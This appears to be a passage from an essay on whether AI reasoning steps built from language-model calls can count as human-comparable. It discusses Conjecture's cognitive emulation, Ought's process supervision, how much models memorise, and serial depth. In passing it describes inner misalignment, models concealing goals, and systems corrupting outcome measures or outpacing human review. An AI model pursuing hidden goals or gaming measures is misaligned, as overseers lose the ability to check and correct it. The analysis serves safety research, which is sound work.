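# Whether an AI reasoning step can be human-like when it draws on far more knowledge, and runs far faster, than any person

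## The proposal to build AI from human-sized reasoning steps

Cognitive emulation (CoEm) is a proposal for building artificial intelligence that solves tasks by reasoning as people do and stays within the range of human abilities. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published it in February 2023. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and an aligned one would have goals that people could safely leave it to pursue. Conjecture thought nobody yet knew how to build an aligned AGI. It wanted a more modest system, one whose abilities its builders could predict because they had put it together from parts they understood.

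Some of those parts would be large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text. A language model can recall more facts than anyone could learn in a lifetime, and it can write in seconds what takes a person hours. The system's small steps may therefore read like a person's working notes even though each step draws on knowledge and speed that no person has.

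### One task in several steps

*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, gives an everyday example of such a system. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. They first make the question specific (what kind of iron, what benefit) and search for papers. For each study, they ask whether it addresses their question in people like them, whether it is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. They discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. If none are left, they broaden the question and search again. Ought admitted that this is far from a great process, but anyone can follow it and see where it went wrong.

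To put one of those questions to a language model, a program sends it the abstract of one study and asks whether the study was a randomised trial. The request and the complete answer together are a *model call*. Both consist of *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word abstract is about 400 tokens. Running the text through all the model's layers once is a *forward pass*, which produces a single token of the answer. The model adds that token to the text and runs again, so a 150-word answer takes about 200 forward passes, one after another.

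The model often writes out intermediate reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before answering. For instance, it might write that the abstract mentions a random allocation list and that the study therefore counts. People can read this reasoning without knowing what computation produced the answer.

A *reasoning step* is the work that one model call does inside a larger system, with a result that someone can inspect before the next step begins. In the iron example, a person could check the list of accepted studies before the system writes a summary. The definition doesn't limit the size of a step, so the designer decides how much work goes into each one. A call can return one word or many thousands of tokens, and a single call could handle the whole question "should I take iron?"

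### What Conjecture proposed

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* proposes building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company expected this approach to be slower, but accepted that for the sake of safety. For example, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger than IBM's older Deep Blue and in some sense simpler, since Deep Blue took a great deal of custom human work.

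Conjecture wanted its emulation to be "logical" rather than physical, reproducing thought processes instead of neurons. It would use neural networks or ordinary code, whichever was convenient, to build a system that people could understand directly. A physical emulation would be closer to an "em", the economist Robin Hanson's word for a simulation of a particular human brain. Some people regard ems as a fairly safe route to AI because they trust the copying to preserve the person, but the copy would still be a black box.

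*Magic*, with a capital, is Conjecture's word for computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most of modern machine learning. Conjecture granted that useful systems would need some Magic, but asked builders to use as little as possible and to keep track of where they used it. A *leak* is unaccounted-for behaviour in the background of a component that otherwise does what a human mind would logically do. Conjecture modelled this approach on the programming language Rust, which rules out unsafe memory access by default and makes programmers mark any exception with the keyword "unsafe", so that readers of the code know where to look for trouble.

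Conjecture also counted much of human intuition as Magic, which makes it harder to say what being good at chess for human reasons would mean. One commenter under the post, who described himself as an average club player, wrote that he looks only a few moves ahead and relies mostly on an opaque sense of which moves are good, trained by playing many games and solving puzzles. AlphaZero seemed to him to play the same way. If he is right about himself, a machine that was good at chess for human reasons would also rely heavily on Magic.

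The last element of the proposal was a limit on capabilities. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, kept finding new abilities in it long after its release, and Conjecture wanted builders to know beforehand that a system would stay within the human range. Its reason was that people design laws, contracts and workplaces on the tacit assumption that the agents in them have human capacities, and have long experience of what goes wrong among such agents and how to contain it. Conjecture therefore proposed a litmus test, the *swap test*. In any scheme that involves people, one should be able to "swap those humans for CoEms without breaking or drastically altering their behavior". Conjecture thought a system that failed the test was probably just "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

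The post omitted most technical detail, citing other companies' race to build the most powerful AI they could. It described composing simpler systems but did not specify their size. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) was a little more concrete. It proposed that builders write out human reasoning explicitly, make the most specific module that could do each piece, use language models sparingly, and keep a person in the loop. By December 2024 the company was calling its approach "Cognitive Software".

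Conjecture claimed no credit for the underlying ideas and named several forerunners. These included Ought, which wanted to split long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, and "to a certain degree" the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had proposed a training method in which a person breaks a hard question into subquestions and passes them to copies of a model.

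### Why small steps should keep out alien goals

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it scores well on some measure. Networks with different goals can get the same score. Suppose developers train a model to pick out trustworthy studies, and all the trustworthy studies in the training examples happen to report a benefit. A model that looks for sound method and a model that looks for a reported benefit would get identical scores. They would give different answers on a question where the careful trials found no benefit. *Inner misalignment* is when a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. It is a nuisance in a model that sorts abstracts, but the fear is that more capable systems could pursue such a goal across many tasks and conceal it.

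Ought set out the fullest case that small, understandable steps would help. The forum version of its essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* contrasts systems in which people supervise the individual reasoning steps with systems that developers optimise end to end, on final results alone. An end-to-end business adviser would learn from eventual profits, while a process-based one would imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. Any measure of results is a stand-in for what people want, and it may be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt the measure than to do the job. If developers instead choose each part because they have an argument that it fills its role, there is no final score for the system to game.

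Dividing a system into parts with sensible names does not make each part's work understandable to a person. Ought's example was MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which has three networks: one turns observations into an internal state, one predicts the next state, and one predicts values and moves. DeepMind trained all three together to maximise reward, so the second network, the "world model", only has to be useful to the other two and need not represent the world in a way a person could interpret. A step keeps its intended meaning only if developers train and judge it on its own small task.

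Ought wrote only a few lines about inner misalignment. It argued that such failures are most likely when a model can hide extensive knowledge from people, as if it had developed branches of science that they cannot follow. "With limited compute and limited neural memory, the risk is lower," it wrote. Conjecture argued more broadly in its July introduction that training one network end to end to choose actions produces goals through a process nobody understands, whereas explicit human-style reasoning leaves little room for such goals.

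Neither organisation had experimental evidence that small steps prevent unwanted goals. There was some early evidence that supervising steps need not reduce performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes a comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which rewarding each step of the chain of thought worked better than rewarding the final answer, even when judged by final answers. That finding is relevant to whether developers would use the method, but not to whether it prevents unwanted goals.

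That argument depends on limits to both compute and "neural memory". A designer can limit compute, at least roughly, by keeping calls short. "Neural memory" is less clear. It could mean the internal state that a system carries from one step to the next, which a designer can restrict to readable text. It could also mean what the network has stored in its weights, and in that sense a large language model is about the least limited system yet built. A system could therefore satisfy Ought's condition on the first reading and badly fail it on the second.

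### The question about speed

In March 2023 three readers published *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (the misspelling is in the title). They asked what the building blocks would be, and how anyone could predict what an understandable system would later be able to do. They pointed out that full knowledge of a two-year-old's brain would not reveal what the same brain could do at thirty. A commenter asked a question that has kept coming up about the proposal. If an AI has human-level capabilities and its job includes writing, but it can write long texts in seconds, around the clock, is it still within the range of human capabilities?

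Someone evidently replying for Conjecture promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A reader later asked whether it was still coming, but the thread contains no answer. Commenters under Conjecture's original post had already objected to running human-like systems fast or in many copies when Igor Ivanov posted further questions about the proposal on the forum LessWrong that April.

Charlotte, one of the three authors, gave a reason in the list itself to doubt that the question can be dismissed by treating speed as a matter of quantity and capability as a matter of kind. In her view, people and advanced AIs can both in principle compute anything computable, so they differ in whether they can finish a task in finite time with few enough errors. If so, a bound that leaves out time does little to limit capability.

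The swap test supports the same conclusion. A small magazine might have one writer and one editor, who reads every article before publication. If a system that delivered forty articles before lunch replaced the writer, any one of them could have come from the writer, but the editor could no longer read them all, and the magazine would lose the check it relied on.

The commenter asked about speed and endurance but not about knowledge, which is a separate matter. A system could draw on everything in its training text, or almost none of it, whether it runs fast or slow.

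### Three meanings of "human-comparable"

Much of the disagreement arises because "human-comparable" can mean three things. A reasoning step can be human-comparable in its *result*, if a competent person given the same task would return much the same answer. It can be human-comparable in its *process*, if it reaches the answer by operations like the ones a person would go through. It can also be human-comparable in its *limits*, if it has no more knowledge or speed than a person would.

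The screening step from the iron review shows how a model can give the same answer as a person without reasoning the same way. A trained reviewer and a language model both read an abstract and answer that the trial was randomised. The reviewer found the sentence about random allocation. The model may have used that sentence too, or it may have recognised a well-known trial and recalled from its weights what other texts say about it, making almost no use of the abstract. If the journal later attaches a correction to the abstract saying that the allocation was not random, a model that relies on recall gets the answer wrong. Gritta, Paul and colleagues warn in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that scoring AI agents by accuracy can hide skipped steps and a reliance on outdated knowledge in the weights.

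Suppose instead that the model works from the sentence, as the reviewer would. It then meets the test for result and, as far as anyone can tell, the test for process. But if it screens ten thousand abstracts in an evening, it fails the test for limits, because no human reviewer could work that fast.

Conjecture makes a claim about process in its chess phrase and a claim about limits in its bound on capabilities. The swap test checks the effect on the surrounding scheme, so it detects results and limits but would miss a strange process that gave ordinary answers at an ordinary pace.

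A method built around human steps can produce a model that doesn't follow them. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the model learns from the question and the final answer, but not from the subquestions used to reach that answer. They noted that the trained model might solve the task "in a totally different way", and regarded this as an advantage because breaking a problem into pieces is often less efficient than solving it as a whole.

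Ought's systems still break the task into steps when they are used, which is a real difference. But Ought uses *process* to mean the order of steps in the system as a whole. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper on Ought's method for answering questions about scientific papers, defines supervision as checking "the outputs or behavior of individual steps". A person who does that sees what each call to the model returned. Each call still runs a neural network, and Ought conceded that such networks are always to some extent the product of optimising for whatever works.

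## What one model call can recall, and whether a person with a library could match it

A neural network's contribution to a reasoning step depends a good deal on what its weights retain from training. A language model with no documents or search engine can often give the year a particular university was founded. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Researchers measure it with closed-book tests, which supply only a question.

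### How a fact gets into the weights and out again

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common hypothesis that attention draws information from the model's input, while the feed-forward networks hold most of the facts from training. The survey adds that there are exceptions.

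In simplified form, a feed-forward network turns a vector x into

f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

The k's and v's are vectors of weights, which researchers call keys and values. The product x·k₁ is large when x matches the pattern in the first key, and the function f suppresses weak matches. Each matching key therefore adds its value to the result, which the layer adds to x.

Suppose the input is "The capital of Burkina Faso is". Attention brings information about the country and the word "capital" together at the last position. Some keys match that combination, and their values push the vector towards "Ouagadougou". Many keys in many layers contribute, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The model doesn't open a document at any point. The weights that produce the answer also help produce many others, so an inspector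 can't find a single place that holds only this fact.

Training stores a fact by adjusting the model's weights slightly each time the fact appears in the text, and the wording can affect how well the model recalls it. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a small experiment with an early version of the model. After training on the same encyclopaedia text ten times, the model answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly. When the team instead had another model rephrase the text ten times and trained on each version once, the score was 28.9%.

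Researchers can also rewrite individual facts by altering weights in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues describe one method that changes tens of thousands of facts. The edits often change other facts unintentionally, so it seems that researchers can find where a fact is stored, but that its storage overlaps too much with that of other facts to edit it cleanly.

### Five thousand lifetimes of reading

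Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it, and its makers have published enough figures to work out the scale. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. The team trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 11.6 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for 50 years, gets through

250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 50 ≈ 2.2 billion words.

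The training text therefore equals about 5,300 lifetimes of reading. Newer models have been trained on more text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a figure of 33 trillion training tokens for its larger model, or about 11,300 lifetimes. Moonshot's later model K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi.

The word count overstates how much there was to learn. Kimi K2's training text includes computer code and passages that a model had rephrased, and much of the text on the web is repetitive. People also learn much by watching, listening and doing, which the calculation leaves out. But even if nine-tenths of the text were repetition, more than 500 lifetimes of reading would remain.

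### How much the weights can hold

To measure how much a model retains of the text it is trained on, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. They drew details such as birth date, university and employer at random. A model could get these details right only by storing them, and information theory gives the minimum number of bits this takes. A birth date, for instance, was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, which is about 16 bits.

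The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 could hold 2.1 trillion bits, or 260 gigabytes, enough for 130 billion of those birth dates.

Real training text is much messier than this. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts junk with one part useful text, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as much useful information as it did without the junk. Marking the useful text, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, raised this to one-half.

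Other set-ups give different constants. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, with 96 training runs, that yielded only about 0.8 bits per parameter. That figure is what the models achieved on the amounts of data tried, so their maximum could be higher. The models in Morris and colleagues' study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether such results extend to a model hundreds of times larger.

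Kimi K2's *mixture-of-experts* structure could also make the estimate too high. In nearly every layer, the feed-forward network consists of 384 small networks, and the model selects eight of them for each token, in addition to one that it always uses, so a forward pass uses about 3% of the parameters. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of this kind stored only about 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size. The model also makes a new selection for each token, so a call that produces a 200-token answer can draw on much more of the stored knowledge than a single forward pass does.

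The best-known estimate of how much a person remembers comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that he used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words or music, then answered questions minutes or days later. Many questions were multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would show. Landauer subtracted what people could guess without having seen or heard the material, then divided the remaining information by the time they had spent on it. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes, give or take a factor of ten.

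| Source of the storage estimate | Bits per parameter | Implied total for Kimi K2 | Multiple of a billion-bit human memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.7 trillion bits | 3,700 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 encounters | 2 | 2.1 trillion bits | 2,100 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 encounters | 1 | 1.0 trillion bits | 1,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 0.8 trillion bits | 800 |

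A higher estimate for people narrows the gap. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements of how fast people take in and act on information, and arrives at about 10 bits per second. In one memory contest, a champion looked at a shuffled deck of cards for under 13 seconds and later recalled the order, which works out at 18 bits per second. Someone who kept 10 bits from every waking second for 70 years would have about 15 billion bits, or nearly 2 gigabytes. Zheng told Scientific American that a lifetime's learning would fit on a small thumb drive. Kimi K2 still holds more than 50 times as much, even by the lowest estimate for the model.

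Counting hardware would reverse the result, because the brain has somewhere between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses and would have more storage than Kimi K2 if each held a few bits. Merkle objects to this method because the brain is highly redundant and nobody knows what share of its synapses contributes to memory. A reasoning step should be judged by how much someone can recall, which Landauer measured more directly. However, his figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which a language model lacks altogether.

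A model doesn't seem to keep an especially large share of its training text. Zheng and Meister count English as five characters a word and about one bit a character, because so much of it is predictable. At that rate, someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 21 bits per second, and Landauer's readers would have kept about a tenth of that. Kimi K2's training text would come to 58 trillion bits, and by the estimates in the table the model could keep between 1% and 6% of it. These calculations are crude, but they suggest that models and people differ mostly in how much text they take in.

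### What models recall in practice

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests which facts a model can produce when asked, which its storage capacity doesn't show. It uses 1,400 questions that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as the founding year of a minor museum, or the field and one actual work of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted them into seven grades of obscurity, mainly by how large a model had to be to answer them. GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest of the models he ranked, with 83.4%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. On the most obscure grade, the best models got between 22% and 28%, and Li attributes some of that to lucky guesses.

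Li defined the grades by what other models could answer, so these percentages are not shares of all human knowledge. They also understate what some models have stored, because a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. But they do show that models can now recall obscure facts. For years Li had asked each new model about Hackergame, a student hacking contest at his university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest.

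A person with a web browser would find it tedious but not hard to look up most of Li's answers, since many came from public databases. At three minutes a question, looking up all 1,400 would take 70 hours.

### Whether recall is separate from reasoning

Knowing a great deal and reasoning well might be separate abilities, even though the same network does both. If so, a model could know far more than any person and still reason in steps about as large as a person's.

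In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for components specific to recall or reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 28 layers. They gave it 30 recall questions, such as the capital of France, and 30 reasoning questions, some of which required inferring the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. They identified the layers, attention components and neurons that responded more to one kind of question, then disabled them. Disabling the recall components reduced recall by 15% and left reasoning almost unchanged. Disabling the reasoning components reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by about 3%. Disabling the same number of random components reduced each ability by about 2%.

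That is weak evidence of partial separation, because it rests on only sixty questions and most of both abilities remained. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers handle recall and later ones reasoning, but only three layers passed their own test for consistent specialisation in reasoning, and two of those were among the first three in the network. Their abstract mentions three families of models, but they ran the experiments on only one. Some of the reasoning questions hardly required reasoning. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model could answer from memory.

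Comparisons between whole models are more persuasive. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, with 284 billion parameters, does worse on knowledge tests than the larger one, with 1.6 trillion, but comes close on reasoning tests when it can write a longer chain of thought. Li found a similar split between knowledge and reasoning. Every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score on his knowledge questions. Newer models scored no higher on them than older ones of the same size, although reasoning per parameter has improved quickly. Reasoning before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average.

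Some effects were much larger than the average, though. Thinking raised the score of DeepSeek's larger V4 model by 17 points, and its score on the second most obscure grade of question rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. The facts must have been in the weights already, so the extra tokens helped the model retrieve them. What a model can recall in one call therefore depends partly on how much the designer lets it write.

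### Facts that no document joins

A model can sometimes give an answer that follows from facts scattered across many documents but that nobody has written down, so a person could not simply look it up in a library.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues showed that models can combine clues scattered across their training data. They fine-tuned models (trained them a little further) on examples that each contained one small clue. In one task, each example gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards, the models could say that the coded city was Paris, and use that to answer other questions about it, without writing a chain of thought. In some cases they succeeded after fine-tuning but failed when the same kind of examples were in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller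 models.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested whether a model could infer the likely explanation for an observation. Researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, with no sample conversations. When they later showed it replies typical of one of these chatbots, it could name the chatbot. The paper also connects this to earlier findings that models take in more from sources that have proved reliable during training than from unreliable ones. If that's right, a model's stored knowledge includes something like judgements about who to believe, though nobody wrote them in.

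Both experiments used small, artificial sets of facts, so they show that models can make such connections, but not how often an ordinary call relies on one. In the iron review, for example, a model might have been trained on one document that says a certain drug reduces stomach acid and another that says people absorb iron poorly when they have too little acid. When asked whether someone should take iron, the model might warn about the drug even if no document in its training mentioned both the drug and iron.

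The model might connect the two facts by recalling both during the call and writing them in its chain of thought, where a reviewer could check each one. Or training might already have joined them in the weights, as happened with the coded city, and the model would give the warning without a derivation. A reviewer would then have to reconstruct the argument before checking it.

### The library defence

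People who think such steps can still be human-comparable reply that people can look up what they don't know. A reviewer who doesn't know how stomach acid affects iron can check a book and carry on, and her reasoning is still human. On this view, a model that remembers the passage doesn't need to look it up, but a person with a library could take the same step.

*The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives this reply some support. Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, who has a failing memory and writes everything important in a notebook. To get to a museum, he looks up the address, while another person, Inga, remembers it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. Under their *parity principle*, if something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened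 inside, it is part of the person's thinking. By this principle, it makes no difference in itself whether knowledge is in the head or on a shelf.

But the same principle makes it harder to compare the weights to a library. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. Hardly any library meets these conditions for its readers. A model's weights are much more like Inga's memory, because they are present in every call and supply their contents without a search. So if function is what matters, the model has a vast memory. Clark and Chalmers give the defence a reason to ignore where the knowledge is stored, but not how the step accesses it.

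A better argument for the defence starts from human expertise. The club player who commented under Conjecture's proposal said he couldn't convey his sense of a good move to anyone else in words, though he could sometimes justify a move afterwards. Doctors and mechanics are often in the same position. If people's reasoning steps regularly rest on thousands of half-remembered cases, then drawing on a large, opaque store of knowledge is an ordinary part of human thought.

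I find no good answer to that as a point about process.

The comparison with human intuition does much less to show that a model call is safe. Conjecture counted human intuition as Magic too, and wanted builders to use as little Magic as possible. A person's intuition also draws on a narrower range of knowledge than a model's. A chess player's intuition covers chess, and anyone can check his record to see how far to trust it. A single model call might draw on chess, soil science and Portuguese tax law together, and few people could judge the combination.

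### Knowing what to look up

The library defence assumes that a person could find the right page. That is reasonable when the question supplies the search terms, as with the founding year of a museum, but less so when the difficulty is seeing which facts are relevant. In the iron example, someone who had never heard that stomach acid matters would have no reason to look up the drug.

GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues built in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching. Skilled people from other fields did far worse than experts in the subject, even with free use of the web. The web presumably contained most of the facts they needed, but they lacked the training to recognise which facts those were and what to do with them.

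Models have since overtaken the experts' average. In 2025 Kimi K2 scored 75.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, without extended thinking. In 2026 DeepSeek's larger V4 model slightly outscored other open models on GPQA and similar tests but trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because experts got them right and most non-experts got them wrong, so comparisons with people on that subset need some care.

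GPQA doesn't isolate recall, since its questions take reasoning as well. A defender could also say that the non-experts just needed longer. Given a library and five years, a good physicist could probably learn enough organic chemistry to answer the chemistry questions. But that changes the claim, because she would by then be a trained chemist. She would have the knowledge the step requires, but she would have needed five years to take a step that took the model one call.

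The claim that a person with a library could match the model is stronger for checking a step than for producing one. If the model's output includes the statements that a drug reduces stomach acid and that low acid hinders iron absorption, a reviewer knows exactly what to look up and can confirm both in a few minutes. She may therefore be able to supervise a step that she could never have produced. This works only if the step includes facts that she can find separately. A bare "don't take iron" or a correct letter on a multiple-choice test would give her no such facts to check.

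### Locating a photograph

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, ordinary photographs and asked where he had taken them, a task at which human experts can also seem uncannily good. One photograph showed little except rocks and the flag of a country that doesn't exist. Alexander had used a screenshot so that the image file would carry no location data. The model correctly placed it in Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep, a settlement near Everest. It failed to locate a close-up of a lawn. A handful of pictures is too few to establish how accurate o3 was, but the Nepal answer is a striking piece of recall.

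Expert players of GeoGuessr are the obvious human comparison. In this online game, players see street-level photographs and mark on a map where they were taken. The best players learn the road markings, utility poles, soils and plants of many countries, and some can name a country after seeing an image for a fraction of a second. The model's result resembles what these players achieve, though the game mostly shows roads and Alexander's image of rocks showed none.

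The process may also be similar. An expert player sees reddish soil and a certain kind of pole, and a country comes to mind. Asked why, the player can point to the soil and the pole, but may have responded to a dozen other features without noticing. A model can likewise list the colour of the rock and the lack of vegetation, but a reader can't tell from the list whether those features produced the answer. Both explanations have some value because they name things another person can look for in the picture, but neither is a full record of how the answer came about.

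A newcomer with a library would struggle. Books about the Himalayas are easy to find for someone who already suspects the Himalayas, but "grey rubble" is too vague to be a useful search term. Searching by image would help, because the newcomer wouldn't have to describe the scene, and a good enough tool might lead them to Nepal. The tool would then be replacing the expert's ability to recognize the scene.

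Expert players are a limited comparison because they spend years acquiring this ability and it helps them little in other fields. o3 recognised the rocks and could also answer questions about iron absorption or contract law with no further training. Checking o3's answer is much easier than identifying the place unaided. Given the name Gorak Shep, anyone can compare the photograph with others from the area and see whether the rocks look the same.

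## How much thinking fits into a few seconds, and whether speed alone matters

A model can write in seconds an answer that would take a person with a library hours. If a piece of work takes N steps, one after another, and each step takes t seconds, the whole takes

T = N × t

seconds. A machine can therefore finish sooner in two ways. In a *pure speed-up*, t falls and N stays the same, so the machine goes through the same steps in less time. In *compression*, N falls because each step does more.

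Suppose a model is screening a study on iron supplements. It might write out a judgement on the study's method, participants and risk of bias, and then give a verdict. On a faster chip it writes the same sentences sooner, so the step's contents don't change and a reviewer can check the same points. If developers instead compress the step by training the model to return "exclude" straight away, the reviewer gets only that word.

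Most of the methods in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, either shorten t or reduce N. Better cooling, higher clock speeds and chips with a model's weights built into the circuits shorten t. To reduce N, developers can prune the chain of thought, give the model a larger vocabulary so that one token covers more text, or train it to do in a few forward passes what it used to write out. That last method would first replace the written words with vectors, which people can't read.

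### How deep one forward pass can go

*Serial depth* is the number of operations that must happen one after another. In a forward pass, each layer works on the output of the layer below it. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so one pass consists of 61 rounds of work. A longer prompt increases the work in each round but doesn't change the number of rounds.

Each token the model writes adds 61 rounds of computation, one for each layer. The model takes the new token as input, so the bottom layer of the next pass can use a result that took all 61 layers to work out. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 12,200 rounds.

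Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model can do without writing anything down in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people, such as who instructs whom, and on questions that join several of these facts. A two-hop question might ask for the instructor of Jennifer's instructor, and a four-hop question joins four facts. The models had to give the answer as the next token. For two hops, 20,000 practice questions were enough, but three hops took ten times as many and four hops a hundred times as many.

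Yao and colleagues could identify the intermediate people inside a four-hop model, with earlier ones in shallow layers and later ones in deeper layers. They also proved that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the number of hops. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentVidBench* that, for a transformer of fixed depth, there is therefore some task it can't solve in one pass once the chain is long enough. The result assumes limits on the model's width, numerical precision and number of attention heads. It also assumes, roughly, that where each layer attends doesn't depend on the question, which need not hold in real models. The result concerns the worst case, so a model might still do well on most chains it meets.

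An and colleagues built a test of 100 questions about videos, each requiring several dependent steps. GPT-5 answered 29% correctly in a single turn and 49% when it could go back and inspect parts of the video, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve. Each inspection also gave GPT-5 new evidence, so its gain doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

A pass can go much deeper when the prompt contains all the facts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculate that the longest chain a model with L attention layers can follow in one pass has between

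2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2

steps, depending on the order in which the prompt lists the facts. With three layers that means three or four steps, and a three-layer model that they trained did reach the predicted maximum. The limit grows so fast because a layer can work on several parts of the chain at once. Suppose the prompt says that A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. One layer can join the first two links while it also joins the last two, and the next layer can join the results. The joined stretch doubles in length with each layer. In the best arrangements it triples, because a stretch in the middle can pick up a neighbour at both ends.

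With 61 layers, the lower of the two figures is more than a billion billion steps, which is too high to be a practical limit. Tian and colleagues assume that the matching always works and that each vector has room for everything the model has joined so far. In a real model, the space in each vector and the length of the prompt would limit the number of steps long before the number of layers did.

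The two results probably differ so much because of where the facts are. A model that has all the links in its prompt can join the middle ones before it has worked out the beginning, but a model that has to recall the facts from its weights must look them up in order. It can't look up Robert's instructor until it knows that Jennifer's instructor is Robert. Depth therefore seems to limit what a model can do with recalled facts more than what it can do with facts in its prompt.

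The model in Yao and colleagues' experiment had 12 layers for four hops. At three layers per hop, a 61-layer model would have room for about twenty hops. But if each extra hop kept multiplying the number of practice questions needed by ten, nobody could supply enough for even ten hops, let alone twenty. A model will therefore probably need to write out its steps to connect a long chain of recalled facts, unless it already learned the conclusion in training.

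*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. It treats a forward pass as a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input gets. The "ceiling" of a task is the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with filler before the model answers, its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. The proof lets the input grow without limit while the model stays the same size, so it doesn't show at what input length a particular model would fail.

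One of their test tasks resembles following a shell game. The model gets a list of instructions for rearranging five objects and has to give the final arrangement, which is one of 60 possibilities. Small models that wrote down the arrangement after every instruction solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the written arrangements, accuracy fell to chance. Models that never wrote anything down solved short lists but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers could handle longer lists before failing.

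The researchers also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, which cut accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that every written step is necessary, because shuffling the sentences did no harm, and a model that kept only the beginning of its chain did well mainly when that part already stated the answer. The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* show that on some tasks the model has to write something down, but this could in principle be a code that no person understands.

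### A 1,500-word report

A model that generates 100 tokens a second can write a 1,500-word report on iron supplements, about 2,000 tokens, in 20 seconds. A typist working at 40 words a minute would need about 37 minutes.

The model goes through 2,000 × 61 = 122,000 layers in sequence. A 1982 argument by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard gives a rough estimate for the typist. They pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people recognise things in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must recognise them in about a hundred steps in a row. A hundred steps per half second is 200 a second, or 450,000 over the 2,250 seconds.

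| | Model | Typist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 seconds | 2,250 seconds | about 110 |
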